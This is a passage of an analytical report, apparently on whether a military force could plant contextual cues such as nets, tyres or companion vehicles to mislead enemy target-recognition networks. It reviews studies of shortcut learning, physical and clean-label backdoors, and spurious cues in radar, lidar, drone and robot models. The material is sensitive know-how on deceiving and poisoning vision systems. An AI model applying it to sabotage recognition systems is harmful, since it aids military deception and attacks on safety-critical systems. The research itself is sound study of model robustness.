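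|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 90.8% | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle only | 87.3% | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 63.3% | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Position of the square only | 5.2% | 6.9% | 5.2% |

The first column suggests that more varied scenes did not remove the shortcut. However, the random split makes the background unusually easy to exploit. The radar recorded each view in four polarisations (orientations of the transmitted and received waves), producing four images of the same vehicle on the same ground from the same direction. If each image has a 70% chance of going into the training set, there is a 97% chance (1 − 0.3³) that at least one of a test image's three companions is there. Shaya trained on only 28,800 images to save computation, but the chance was still about 65%. Images from neighbouring directions add more near-duplicates. A network could therefore score highly from the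 background alone by remembering particular pieces of ground.

The results on new scenes support this reading. Background-only accuracy fell from 75.6% to 6.9%, barely above what the position of the square alone would allow. The network had learned which vehicle stood on which ground, and almost none of this applied elsewhere. A force planting a cue would need a kind of setting that the network recognises even at sites it has never encountered, such as any launcher under any net. Neither radar collection tests whether networks learn that kind of cue.

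Removing the background raised accuracy on new ground from 22.8% to 30.8%, with gains in all three new scenes. So the network trained on whole images had been using the background, and it made mistakes as a result. This is more direct evidence of dependence than the background-only scores, because the whole images also contained the vehicle and the network could have ignored the background.

But the background outside the square accounts for only a small part of the total loss. When the scene changed, the network trained on whole images lost 74 points, and the network trained on vehicles alone still lost 64. Trees and buildings also change the appearance of the vehicle itself, by hiding parts of it from the radar and overlaying it with their own reflections. Some of the remaining loss may also come from ground inside the square, because the "vehicle only" images are 80 pixels on each side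 and the typical vehicle fits in a 45-pixel box, which leaves more than two thirds of the image as background.

ATRNet-STAR provides limited evidence about military target recognition models for two reasons. Many of its 40 classes are ordinary cars and trucks of similar size, which are hard to tell apart by radar, so using the background would help a network more than it would in telling a tank from a lorry. The new scenes were also only unfamiliar, whereas switching vehicles between familiar surroundings would make the background point to the wrong class.

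Shaya tested classifiers, which receive a small image of one vehicle, whereas many military systems first have to find the vehicle. Liu and colleagues ran six detectors on the same two splits and measured average precision, which rewards finding and naming vehicles without false alarms. The detectors scored between 83.5% and 95.5% on the random split and between 20.4% and 37.2% on new scenes. In woodland, most of them held up better than most of the classifiers. This fits the idea that a detector concentrates on a smaller region, but the detectors and classifiers were scored with different measures. Nobody blanked out the vehicles in these runs, so it is unknown how much of the drop on new scenes was due to background.

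### A class that is missing from one setting

Another of Shaya's experiments resembles a planted pairing more closely, although it concerns the angle of view. He trained networks on ATRNet-STAR images taken with the radar pointed down at two different angles. Thirty of the 40 vehicle types appeared at both angles, and the other ten only at the first. He tested the networks at the second angle, and rotated the groups so that each type was in turn left out of the training images at that angle.

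Networks trained at 15 and 60 degrees and tested at 60 recognised the types absent from the 60-degree training images in 9.0% of cases. Accuracy was 22.4% when training included no type at 60 degrees, so showing the networks other vehicles at the new angle made them worse at recognising the absent ones. They labelled 89.5% of the images of absent types as a type they had seen at 60 degrees. Shaya suggests that the angle had become a cue for the class, because only certain types appeared at that angle in training. The effect was smaller when the two angles were closer. Accuracy fell from 41.0% to 28.7% at a gap of 30 degrees and from 71.0% to 68.6% at 15 degrees.

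Suppose an enemy has photographed many kinds of vehicle in the open but launchers only under nets. If its network treats open ground as Shaya's networks treated the steep angle, it would tend to mistake a bare launcher for some other vehicle. The enemy would also have little warning, because the network would still perform well on every vehicle it had learned to recognise in the open. Shaya's networks identified the types they had seen at 60 degrees in 68.6% of cases. But changing the angle alters the radar image of the vehicle as well as its surroundings, so the size of the effect may not carry over to nets.

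### Pretraining on radar images

Engineers might hope that training a network on more radar images would make it focus on vehicles. Li and colleagues trained one such network, SARATR-X, on about 180,000 radar images of vehicles, ships, aircraft and other objects. Instead of using labels, they hid parts of each image and had the network predict features of the hidden parts. They combined 14 collections partly because they knew of MSTAR's background problem and wanted more varied scenes.

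Shaya adapted SARATR-X to the same tasks and compared it with ConvNeXt, which had been trained on everyday photographs. With the vehicle removed, SARATR-X scored 79.2% on MSTAR and ConvNeXt scored 73.3%. On the standard split of ATRNet-STAR, they scored 67.5% and 63.3%. The two networks scored almost the same on whole images, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the difference. On new scenes, removing the background raised SARATR-X's accuracy by 9.3 points, from 16.8% to 26.1%, and ConvNeXt's by 8 points.

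Shaya concludes that SARATR-X relies more on the background, but the comparison has weaknesses. SARATR-X was pretrained on images that included MSTAR, so it had already processed the clutter on which Shaya tested it. This overlap cannot explain its advantage on ATRNet-STAR, which was not among the 14 pretraining collections. SARATR-X also started from weights learned on photographs, so the comparison is between training on photographs followed by radar images and training on photographs alone. The two networks differ in design and input size as well. Shaya suggests that predicting hidden parts of radar images teaches a network a great deal about terrain, but has not tested this.

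Pretraining on radar data does not appear to have removed the dependence on background, but pretraining on photographs can help in some cases. Li and colleagues (2023) found that a smaller version of ConvNeXt reached only 55% accuracy on MSTAR when trained from scratch. Starting from weights learned on photographs raised this to 98% and reduced the network's reliance on clutter, although clutter still received 50% of the credit, the highest share among the eight networks.

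### Satellites, drones and ordinary cameras

Shaya mentions a similar shortcut in parallel work on ships in radar images from the European Sentinel-1 satellites, where location and ship size explain much of what the networks learn, but he leaves the measurements to a separate paper. Radar clutter is an unusual cue, and a camera records much more of a vehicle's shape. Drones mostly carry ordinary cameras, so experiments on everyday photographs are some guide to what to expect from drone footage. They are a poorer guide to thermal images, which have no colour and show heat instead of surface patterns.

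Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 image models without retraining them. They used software to remove the main object from 1,137 photographs and fill the gap with plausible background. Six representative models still named the missing object in 13.3% of cases on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among the 1,000 classes. About a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 classes most similar to the correct one, roughly nine times the rate expected by chance. The models' training photographs showed whole objects, and nobody had deliberately paired those objects with particular settings.

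The researchers then pasted objects into nearly a million new scenes, with backgrounds ranging from suitable for the object to thoroughly unsuitable. Every model's average accuracy fell steadily as the mismatch grew, by 9 to 19 points between the most and least suitable backgrounds. Natural scenes caused most of the interference, while some roads, rooms and other human surroundings made no difference or even helped. Bersch and colleagues suggest that natural scenes may create stronger expectations about what belongs in them, but they have not tested this. If they are right, fields and forests would make better contextual cues than towns.

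Recognition sometimes failed even though the model had found the object. In some of one widely used network's errors, many parts of the image pointed to the correct class, but the final step chose another. The correct class was among the top five candidates in 98.7% of these cases, so a user who looked beyond the first answer might still identify a vehicle in an unexpected setting. But most of the loss in accuracy came from cases in which few parts of the image pointed to the object.

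Recognition models seem to depend more on background when the object is small, as vehicles often are in pictures taken from the air. Meivar and Avidan gave ten large pretrained networks an object and had them search about 845,000 others for one of the same class. With everything around the object covered in grey, the networks kept between 28% and 67% of their normal accuracy. They kept 80% on average for the largest third of objects, but only 20% for the smallest third. The grey itself causes part of this loss, as described above, so the percentages do not measure dependence on background exactly. Still, the difference between large and small objects suggests that a model would rely largely on the surroundings to recognise a vehicle covering a few dozen pixels of a drone frame.

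### Does a larger model depend on background less?

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly suggests that target recognition models do not depend on background. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, examined 18 versions of CLIP and related models, which learn from pictures and their captions. The researchers used image-editing software to place objects in 20 kinds of setting, then identified the part of each picture that had driven the model's answer. They counted a wrong answer as a background error if it was driven mainly by the area outside the object.

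Three of the models were trained on the same data and differed mainly in size. Background errors made up 16.9% of the smallest model's mistakes, 16.4% of the middle one's and 17.8% of the largest one's. The largest made slightly fewer mistakes overall, so background errors affected about 6.8% of all pictures for both the smallest and the largest model. When the researchers shrank the objects, the share of mistakes due to background rose to 35.5%, 33.8% and 32.7%, from smallest to largest model. Patch size made more difference than model size. Of two models trained on the same collection, the one that processed pictures in 32-pixel patches made 50.7% of its mistakes because of the background when objects were small, compared with 30.5% for the one that used 16-pixel patches.

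These figures also show that background is only one cause of failure. Before the objects were shrunk, most mistakes on the edited pictures were confusions between similar classes, such as a chimpanzee and a siamang. Researchers who only compare accuracy in common and uncommon settings can therefore overestimate how much a model depends on background. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025), two CLIP models scored about 10% and 6% lower on animals in unusual settings. The gaps hardly changed when the researchers removed the backgrounds, so something else about the pictures must have caused most of the difference in those models.

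Large vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, have the same weakness. According to *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), they may follow background cues even when the object is absent. Li, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *ORIC*, measured both errors that a switch is meant to produce. They first asked GPT-5 50 yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in a picture, and it answered all of them correctly. They then kept the pictures but asked about other objects, which were either present in an unlikely setting or absent from a likely one. GPT-5's score fell to about 61 out of 100, not far above guessing. It missed a prominent train in a picture of an office and reported a ball that was not there in a picture of a baseball field.

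Some of that fall may have other causes, since the new questions were about different objects, which may have been smaller or harder to see. On a larger test with 2,000 questions, GPT-5 scored 78.6 and Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with only about 8 billion weights, scored 79.6. Two detectors that search for any object named in words scored about 72.

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared models of different sizes on 124 kinds of misleading cue. In about a third of these, an object suggests another that usually accompanies it, much as a fuel truck might suggest a launcher. All 15 models scored worse than guessing on the original pictures, but that exaggerates the problem, because the researchers had built the test from questions that GPT-4o got wrong. A comparison between two sizes of Meta's Llama model is more informative, since neither was used to choose the questions.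 The version with 90 billion weights scored higher than the one with 11 billion on ordinary questions (78.2% to 73.1%) but lower on the misleading ones (31.5% to 37.9%). With only 124 misleading pictures, the second difference could be chance, but there is no sign that the extra size helped on these.

GPT-5, Llama 3.2 and the other models in these two studies have successors, which may do better. But an army would usually train such a model further on its own battlefield pictures, which could undo any improvement.

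## What happens when someone plants the cue on purpose?

The closest published experiment to a planted cue used traffic lights in a driving simulator. In *Bait and Switch*, Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020) imagined an attacker who rents electronic billboards beside the traffic lights in a town where engineers are training a self-driving car. During training, the billboards show a different picture for each colour of the light. Workers label the car's camera images honestly, and the attacker never edits the data. Once the car is in service, the attacker swaps the pictures.

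### Billboards beside traffic lights

The car's network was a ResNet-18, the same type that Hermann and colleagues trained on circles and birds. It classified images from the car's camera as red, yellow or green. Patel and colleagues first trained it on 31,200 images from one simulated town, where it scored 99.57%. It scored only 65.51% in a second town, which gave its owners a reason to fine-tune it, or train it further, on local images. After fine-tuning on images without billboards, it scored 98.25% on test images from the second town that did contain them, so the presence of billboards alone caused few errors.

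The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with billboards at some of the town's 37 lights. A billboard showed a dog when the light was green, a cat when it was red and a fish when it was yellow. In the test it showed a cat for green, a fish for red and a dog for yellow, so every picture pointed to a wrong colour. The network's accuracy fell as follows:

| Lights with a billboard in training | Tested at those lights | Tested at all 37 lights | All 37 lights, billboards moved a few metres |
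|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 77% | 85% | 84% |
| 5 | 69% | 75% | 75% |
| 9 | 64% | 73% | 72% |
| 18 | 62% | 63% | 60% |
| 37 | 33.89% | (same test) | 35% |

The three lights paired with billboards supplied roughly 3,000 of the 37,200 training images. The other 34 lights had no billboard, so the network had to read them by their colour, yet its accuracy at the three paired lights still fell by 21 points. Exceptions seem to have helped less here than in the experiment with coloured borders, where a few preserved most of what the network had learned, but the two kinds of exception differ. Some photographs in the border experiment had a border of the wrong colour, which taught the network that borders can mislead. A light without a billboard teaches the network to read lights, but not which clue to use when the two conflict. By the same reasoning, pictures of a launcher in an unrelated place, such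 as a factory yard, would probably do less to break a planted cue than pictures of a launcher on the open ground where the decoys usually stand.

The network also followed billboards at lights that had none in training. If every light supplied the same number of test images, accuracy at those lights works out to about 86%, 76%, 76% and 64% when 3, 5, 9 and 18 lights, respectively, were paired with billboards in training.

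With all 37 lights paired, accuracy was close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. A network that relied only on the billboards would have scored zero, because every swapped picture indicated the wrong answer. Perhaps the billboard was out of view in some images, or the network still gave the light itself some weight.

Fine-tuning only the last layers of a network, as engineers often do, gave partial protection. With 18 lights paired, accuracy at those lights was 73.7% when the researchers retrained 21% of the weights, 65.7% when they retrained 42%, and 62.4% when they retrained them all. The choice of billboard images made little difference. With another set of images and the same number of lights, accuracy fell from 99.28% to 64%.

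### From traffic lights to launchers

Some of this applies to reconnaissance. The attacker changed only the scene, as an observed force would, and armies also fine-tune existing networks on local images. The billboards also worked at new lights and in slightly different positions, so a network can learn a planted cue that still works at new sites. This could not be tested with the radar collections.

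But the simulation made the cue unusually easy to learn. A billboard with an animal on it is much larger and more vivid than a traffic light, whereas military nets are meant to blend in. The network gave one answer per image and did not have to draw a box around the light, so nothing directed it to the right part of the picture. The simulator also changed the billboards at exactly the right moment every time, but real crews make mistakes with nets, and enemy labellers make mistakes with decoys.

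Another, less obvious advantage is that each light appeared in all three colours at the same junction, so only the billboard, apart from the light itself, could indicate the colour. Real launchers and decoys would stand at different sites, perhaps with different tracks, trees and shadows around them, and a model might learn one of those differences instead of the net. If it did, the force would not know, and on the day of the switch it would reverse a cue that the model had never used.

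The task was also small, with three classes, 37 lights and a network of 11 million weights, and nobody retrained the network after the swap. A real force might do better than the simulated attacker in one respect, because it decides where all its launchers stand and could attempt a complete pairing without renting a billboard at every junction. Completeness mattered in the simulation, where going from 18 paired lights to all 37 lowered accuracy from 62% to 34%, a larger drop than going from 3 to 18.

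### How few pictures are enough?

Three lights out of 37 still made up 8% of the training images. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) tested a far smaller share in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*. They used three standard collections of tiny pictures, each with 50,000 or 60,000 training pictures: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion (clothing) and CIFAR10 (animals and vehicles). They added a fixed pattern to a few pictures from one class, such as the zeros, and kept the labels correct. The pattern was either a small mark in the corner or random speckle over the whole picture.

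To find out whether a network had connected the pattern with the class, they added the pattern to test pictures and calculated:

spurious score = share of test pictures x for which f(x with pattern) − f(x) > 0.1

Here f is the probability the network gives to the chosen class. With the strongest speckle, three training examples raised the score significantly for both classes tested in each of the three collections, and in some cases a single example was enough.

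A network can raise the probability of "zero" by ten points and still classify the picture as "seven", so a higher score does not necessarily mean more mistakes. Accuracy on pictures with the pattern began to drop noticeably at around 10 to 100 examples, less than 0.2% of the training set. Some patterns also lowered the accuracy of networks trained without them.

Even a perfect learner would draw conclusions from so few pictures. Suppose it starts with no opinion about a net and considers every possible reliability equally likely. After n pictures that contain the net, all of them launchers, it puts the probability that the next one shows a launcher at (n + 1)/(n + 2). The log-odds weight of the net is then:

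w = ln(n + 1)

Three pictures give the cue a weight of 1.39, the same as a view of the vehicle that is right 80% of the time. A hundred give it a weight of 4.62, about the same as a sharp view that is right 99% of the time. The important condition is that no picture contradicts the cue, which a rare cue can meet more easily than a common one.

Faint cues often failed, however. On CIFAR10, the ResNet and VGG networks, two common families of image network, could not learn the small corner mark from a few examples. Across the seven patterns, the score rose with the pattern's strength, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.98. In a simplified mathematical model, Yang and colleagues also found that the effect jumps as soon as the share of examples rises above zero, if the cue is strong compared with its variation from picture to picture. Unlike a digital pattern, which is identical every time,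 a net hangs differently on every vehicle and looks different from every angle, so it would probably need more examples.

An experiment with ordinary photographs comes closer to the military case. The NICO++ collection has 55,838 training images of 60 kinds of object in six settings, including autumn, grass, water and dim light. Yang and colleagues removed every training picture with one of these settings, then put back a few that showed a single kind of object in it. They fine-tuned a network on the altered set and counted how often it mistook other objects in that setting for the chosen kind. Ten photographs caused a significant increase in five of nine trials. A hundred photographs did so in every trial where the setting was dim light or grass.

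All of these tests add the cue to the wrong object, as a force would by putting a decoy under the launchers' nets. None measures how often a network misses the right object when the cue is absent. A rare cue is unlikely to cause such misses, because nearly all the training pictures of the object lack it. Showing a few launchers under a distinctive net might therefore help a force draw fire onto decoys later, but to hide launchers by removing the net, it would probably have to show them under it in almost every picture.

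### Deleting the pictures afterwards

If the enemy finds and deletes the misleading pictures, the model it has already trained does not change, and training a new one from scratch takes time and computing power. Yang and colleagues tested two quicker remedies on networks that had learned the strongest speckle from 3 to 100 examples. One was to continue training on the remaining pictures for as long as the original training had lasted. The other, called group influence, estimates what the weights would have been without the deleted pictures and adjusts the weights to match. Neither noticeably lowered the spurious score in any of the three collections.

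The first remedy probably failed because the remaining pictures did not contain the speckle, so training on them did little to change the network's response to it. Training a new network without the examples should work, since its training data would not contain the link. After a switch, the enemy would also have pictures in which the cue is wrong, which Yang and colleagues did not include in their test. Adding correctly labelled pictures of bare launchers and netted decoys would directly train the model not to rely on the shortcut, so it should repair the model better than deleting the old pictures and continuing to train.

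### Is a planted cue a backdoor?

Security researchers have studied backdoors much more than planted cues. In the simplest kind of backdoor attack, which the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) calls dirty-label, the attacker adds a trigger pattern to some training examples and gives them a false label. In the clean-label kind, the attacker leaves the labels correct and relies on changing how the network represents the picture.

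He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, argue that a backdoor is closely related to a spurious correlation. Suppose an attacker inserts the meaningless word "mb" into favourable film reviews and labels them negative. In the training data, "mb" then predicts a negative label very well, although it has nothing to do with a film's quality. The model learns this link as it would any other shortcut, and labels a favourable review negative when the attacker adds "mb" to it. In their review of distribution shift and AI safety, Liu and colleagues go further and call the trigger a spurious feature. They note that the two fields have stayed largely separate and suggest that each could use the other's remedies.

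The argument fits planted cues well up to this point. The billboards also predicted the label in training without causing it, and the attacker chose when that link would change. But He et al. tested language models, poisoning 20% of the training examples and changing their labels, and false labels greatly affect how a network learns.

A false label changes the network more than a correct one, because the training push is weak when the network already predicts the label. Suppose a network already recognises vehicles by shape and gives the right class a probability of 99%. A picture of a truck with a trigger and the false label "launcher" gives a push of 0.99, because the network gives that label almost no probability. A correctly labelled picture of a launcher with the same trigger gives a push of only 0.01, so the network barely changes. To fit the false label, the network has to use something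 other than the vehicle's shape.

A planted cue can make up for this weakness by appearing more often than false labels can. An attacker has to keep false labels rare, or the model will start to fail on ordinary pictures and inspectors will notice. But a force can show its cue, such as a net, in every picture of a launcher from the first day, before the model has learned the launcher's shape. This also makes the cue harder to single out statistically, since launch tubes are just as closely tied to the label "launcher" as the net is.

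Success rates from the backdoor literature are a poor guide to how well planted cues would work, even when the triggers are real objects. Han, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used two traffic cones as a trigger and made a real unmanned vehicle drive across its lane. On a public dataset, their attack succeeded about 96% of the time with less than 3% of the training images poisoned. One version used false lane labels. The other used labels that looked correct, but digitally altered the images so that each became a different road scene when the training software shrank it. Someone who can only rearrange the scene can't change the labels or the image files.

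### Real objects with honest labels

The clearest failure of a correctly labelled cue comes from photographs of faces. For *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* (2024), Dao, Le and colleagues photographed ten volunteers with and without accessories such as sunglasses. As a baseline for more elaborate attacks, they added correctly labelled pictures of one person in sunglasses to the training set, making up 5% or 10% of that person's pictures. They then tested whether the network mistook a second person in sunglasses for the first.

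In four of the five pairs of people, the added pictures never made the network mistake one person for the other. In the fifth pair, it did so in 35% of cases with the smaller share of added pictures and 81.5% with the larger share. But the network confused those two people 26% of the time even without the added pictures. Dao and colleagues think it had already learned to associate glasses with the first person, whose ordinary eyeglasses were visible in other training photographs. Removing the training pictures with strong trigger features sharply reduced the confusion. The attack worked reliably on all five pairs only when the researchers added specially calculated noise to the training images, which raised its success rate to between 85% and 100%.

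The face network had less left to learn than the traffic-light network, which helps explain why sunglasses failed when billboards at three lights worked. The face network had already learned from a large collection of faces, and its accuracy on ordinary pictures was above 99%. The traffic-light network got a third of its answers wrong when first used in the new town, and the billboards gave it an easy way to improve. The first person also appeared without sunglasses in at least 90% of the training pictures. An army whose model already recognises a launcher well from other sources is closer to the face network, while one dealing with a new type of launcher in blurred footage is closer to the traffic-light network.

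Dao and colleagues also tried a tennis ball as the trigger for pictures of cats, but even with the strongest noise the attack succeeded in only 5% to 36% of cases. They suggest that sunglasses work better because they hide the eyes and nose, which the network needs to recognise a face, while a ball leaves most of the cat visible. If so, a net draped over a launcher should work better as a cue than an object parked next to it.

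The noise-based attacks were also sometimes triggered by accident. When the model was trained with a fake beard as the trigger, similar-looking objects caused the error in 50.8% of tests, compared with 0.7% when the trigger was sunglasses. The enemy could notice a planted cue before the switch if its model began to detect launchers wherever a farmer had spread a net.

A more recent experiment, Parsons and Li's *Mirage* (2026), had mixed results with lidar, which scans a scene with a laser and records it as points in space. They added a compact cluster of points to cars in 16 of 3,260 training scans and left the labels unchanged. When they later added the cluster to pedestrians and cyclists, the detector missed the person and reported a car nearby in 73% of cases on average. They had used another detector to help calculate the cluster's shape. A plain ball of random points, which is closer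 to what someone could achieve with an ordinary object, had the same effect in 42% of cases.

On a second type of detector, the plain ball did better (56.5%) than the calculated shape (47.5%), although Parsons and Li had altered 10% of the training scans and scored the results more leniently. When they counted only confident detections, the plain ball fell to 8% and the calculated shape to 25.5%. In the first detector, both made the person disappear almost every time, so part of the damage may come from the extra points rather than from training. Performance on ordinary scans also dropped by five to eight points, which might alert an engineer. Each result comes from a single training run, and the cluster existed only as data, not as a physical object that someone drove past.

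### Robots that obey the camera angle

Experiments on robots have come closest to pairing a cue with a task throughout training and then fully reversing the pairing in a test. The robots learn from demonstrations, each of which correctly shows the task described in its accompanying instruction. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned π0, a general-purpose model for controlling robots, on a real robot arm. The training demonstrations always showed one task from one camera position and a second task from another. When the researchers asked for the second task from the first position, the robot carried out the first task.

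Xing and colleagues also derive how strongly such a data set ties tasks to settings if its two halves have no task or setting in common:

I = 4 / (C + 4)

I measures dependence on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (each determines the other), and C is the total variety of tasks and settings within the two halves, in bits. If each half has only one task and one setting, C is 0 and I is 1. If each half has eight equally common tasks and eight equally common settings, C is 12 and I falls to 0.25. But the setting still reveals without error which half an example belongs to, so variety only weakens the shortcut, and breaking it takes overlap between the halves. In the military case, pictures of launchers under many kinds of net would leave the pairing intact as long as no decoy appeared under any of those nets.

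In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in simulation. They trained models on one group of tasks seen only from the left and another seen only from the right, then swapped the sides for testing. The basic model never completed the task it was told to do. It often did a task from the group it had seen from that camera angle instead, and scored 0.73 on a measure of reliance on this shortcut. Every demonstration had included the correct instruction, so the model could have relied on the words. A training method designed to separate the task from the viewpoint raised the success rate to 0.58 and cut the shortcut score to 0.05. These models choose movements and follow instructions, so the effect may differ in size in a model that labels vehicles.

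A partial pairing can also mislead a real robot. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a robot had to pull a book from a shelf, either horizontally or, if another book lay on top, vertically. In training, each motion appeared more often with one background colour, and the test used only white, the colour usually paired with the horizontal pull. Researchers traced the failures to demonstrations of the horizontal pull against white, and after they rebalanced the training data, the robot succeeded 84% of the time. A rival method, which looked for whatever distinguished failed attempts from successful ones, identified the stacked book as the cause instead of the background. An analyst who compared the launchers a model missed with the ones it found could make the same mistake, and blame the type of launcher when the missing net was the cause.

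## Can covers, formations and companion vehicles serve as cues?

Covers, formations and companion vehicles could all serve as cues, but only if the model's input includes them. A net over a launcher appears in almost any picture of that launcher. A close crop leaves out a fuel truck parked 40 metres away, and a ring of launch positions fits only in a picture that covers hundreds of metres.

### What each kind of model receives

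In *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion*, Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020) searched satellite images of south-eastern China. They trained one network on squares about 300 metres wide to recognise whole sites, and others on squares 64 or 32 metres wide to recognise parts of a site, such as launch pads and launcher vehicles. Neighbouring pads at Chinese sites are roughly 64 metres apart, so a 32-metre square centred on a launcher contains the vehicle, its cover and part of its pad, but not the next pad. A classifier trained on such squares could learn a net or the concrete under the wheels as a shortcut, but not the formation.

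A detector receives the whole frame, but how much of the frame affects each box depends on the detector's design. Some detectors first propose regions and then classify each one, which makes them behave more like a classifier given a cropped image. Transformer-based detectors compare every image patch with every other, so in principle a truck at the edge of the frame can affect the label of a launcher in the middle.

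Even a transformer may learn a cue only near the place where it appeared in training. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) put a small pattern in the top-left corner of training pictures and falsely labelled every object in them "person". When they moved the pattern within 80 pixels of that corner, it caused the intended error in 13% to 51% of cases on average, depending on its size. Over the whole 640-pixel-wide frame, the average was only about 4%. Training with the pattern in several places made it work across the frame. Drones photograph a parked truck from many directions, so a companion vehicle would appear in varied positions in the pictures without any effort by the observed force.

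A site search works on a larger scale and combines several detections that lie close together. Engineers design such a system to depend on context.

### Nets, cages and tyres

Covers are the hardest cue to crop out because they lie within the vehicle's outline. They also hide part of the vehicle's shape, which makes shape a weaker cue. Such covers include camouflage nets, the improvised cages that crews weld over vehicles to protect against drones, and objects laid on parked aircraft.

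The best-known recent example is a layer of tyres, which a satellite image from August 2023 shows on the wings and fuselage of a Tu-95 bomber at Russia's Engels-2 air base. In October 2024, DroneXL (2024) relayed a report by The Barents Observer that Tu-95MS bombers at Olenya, an air base inside the Arctic Circle, had up to 20 tyres on each wing.

The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* presented a remark by Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, as confirmation of why Russia put tyres on its aircraft. In the transcript of the event, CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*, Moore gave the "classic unclassified example" of a plane seen from above and said that with tyres on the wings, ["a lot of computer-vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane"]. She did not mention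 Russia or bombers in that passage, or give a model, test or error rate. Her remark is reasonable evidence that tyres can disrupt recognition, since her command was testing such models, but it is little evidence of Russia's motive.

The War Zone had inferred the motive from when the tyres appeared, which was around the time Ukraine began using a land-attack version of its Neptune missile and after it had received Storm Shadow missiles. Both missiles are thought to find their targets by comparing an infrared image with stored ones. Other observers suggested that the tyres gave some physical protection against drones. Even a correct account of the motive would not show how a target recognition model would respond to the tyres, because a seeker that matches stored images may not be a trained network.

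Tyres that suddenly appear on a wing also differ from a planted cue because they make the aircraft look unlike the training pictures. The vivid stripes on Russian vehicles described in the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) have the same effect.

Moore wanted users to label pictures of the new appearance and retrain the model on them, but this could turn the tyres into a contextual cue. If every real bomber in those pictures has tyres on it, the retrained model may learn to associate tyres with bombers. Russia also painted silhouettes of Tu-95s on the tarmac at Engels-2, and one satellite image shows them alongside a real Tu-95 covered in tyres. If the silhouettes have no tyres and the labellers mark them as fakes, the tyres would separate real aircraft from imitations in the training data. This pairing would be accidental, and The War Zone does not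 attribute any such plan to Russia.

A cover that misleads one sensor may not mislead another. Ordinary paint and printed patterns work through colour and brightness, which a thermal camera does not record. A net can still change a thermal image by shading the vehicle or trapping warm air, and tyres can change it because they heat and cool at a different rate from an aluminium wing. If Russia did lay out the tyres against infrared seekers, they would have to work in this way. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* also describes large areas of infrared-suppressing paint on Black Sea Fleet warships, very likely meant to break up the ships' outlines. In radar images, a metal cage should be conspicuous because metal reflects radar strongly, while a light fabric net may let much of the signal through.

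These expectations come from physics rather than from tests of recognition models. They matter because an enemy may train a separate model for each sensor. A net that is a strong cue in daylight video but faint in radar would mislead the video model, while the radar model would rely on the vehicle or, as the radar networks did, on the ground around it.

### Missile sites and their layout

Surface-to-air missile sites usually have four to six launch pads in a ring or half-ring around a command post, often with a road connecting them. In *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites*, Marcum, Davis and colleagues (2017) collected 2,209 pictures of such sites around the world. For each one, they added four pictures of ground five kilometres away as counterexamples. The best of their four networks averaged 96.6% accuracy.

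They then trained a network on only 94 Chinese sites and used it to search 88,640 square kilometres that were not in its training data. A clustering program merged its alarms into about 2,100 candidates, which covered 0.15% of the area. Four people with no experience of satellite imagery checked these candidates in 42 minutes on average. They were about as accurate as three people with more experience who had searched without the network for 60 hours. The area had 16 known sites by the end of the study, and the candidates included 15 of them. The network had also detected the sixteenth, but the clustering program discarded it as an isolated alarm.

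The network trained on Chinese sites averaged 98.2% accuracy in its own test, more than the one trained on over 20 times as many sites worldwide. Marcum and colleagues attribute this to Chinese sites being similar to one another. The two test sets also differed, and the Chinese one was probably easier. Still, fewer than a hundred examples were enough for a network to learn a standard kind of position.

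The network learned mainly to recognise a type of site, because the labels did not depend on launchers being present. Crews move launchers between sites and hide them in nearby buildings, so the researchers accepted any picture with a recognisable pattern of launch areas, occupied or empty. They also left out 361 sites whose pads did not fit in the network's window.

It is less clear how much the arrangement of the pads matters. Except for the oldest design, networks trained on colour pictures lost about half a percentage point of accuracy or less when tested on black-and-white ones. Marcum and colleagues argue that shape and the spatial relationships between objects should therefore matter most. That is plausible, but they did not test it by rearranging or erasing the pads. The pictures without sites showed ordinary ground, so round pads and earth banks might have been enough to identify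 a site in any arrangement. One of the 16 sites had a half-ring of pads unlike that of any other Chinese site in the collection, and the network still found it.

Cannaday and colleagues trained a site detector on 101 Chinese sites outside the search area. It produced 354 candidates, including all 16 real sites in the area. They then searched around each candidate for launch pads, missiles, launcher vehicles and groups of launcher vehicles. A small network used the number of each within 150 metres to decide which candidates to keep. This reduced the false alarms from 338 to 39 without losing a real site. The result probably overstates the method's performance somewhat, because the researchers tried more than 200 combinations of methods on the same 16 sites. The method also counts nearby parts without checking whether they form a ring, so it relies more on companion objects than on formation.

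A search of this kind is hard to do without context. Cannaday and colleagues estimate that a detector with 99% accuracy would make about 88,000 mistakes over 10,000 square kilometres. An enemy that ignored pads and neighbouring vehicles for fear of deception would have to check far more false alarms.

Another experiment suggests which parts depend on the pad beneath them. The researchers retrained three of the detectors with pictures of other parts, including empty pads, as counterexamples. They then added each detector's score to the site score and ranked the candidates again. The table gives the average rank of the 16 real sites. Lower is better, and a perfect ranking would give 8.5.

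| Score added to the site score | Original detector | Detector retrained to reject other parts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8 | – |
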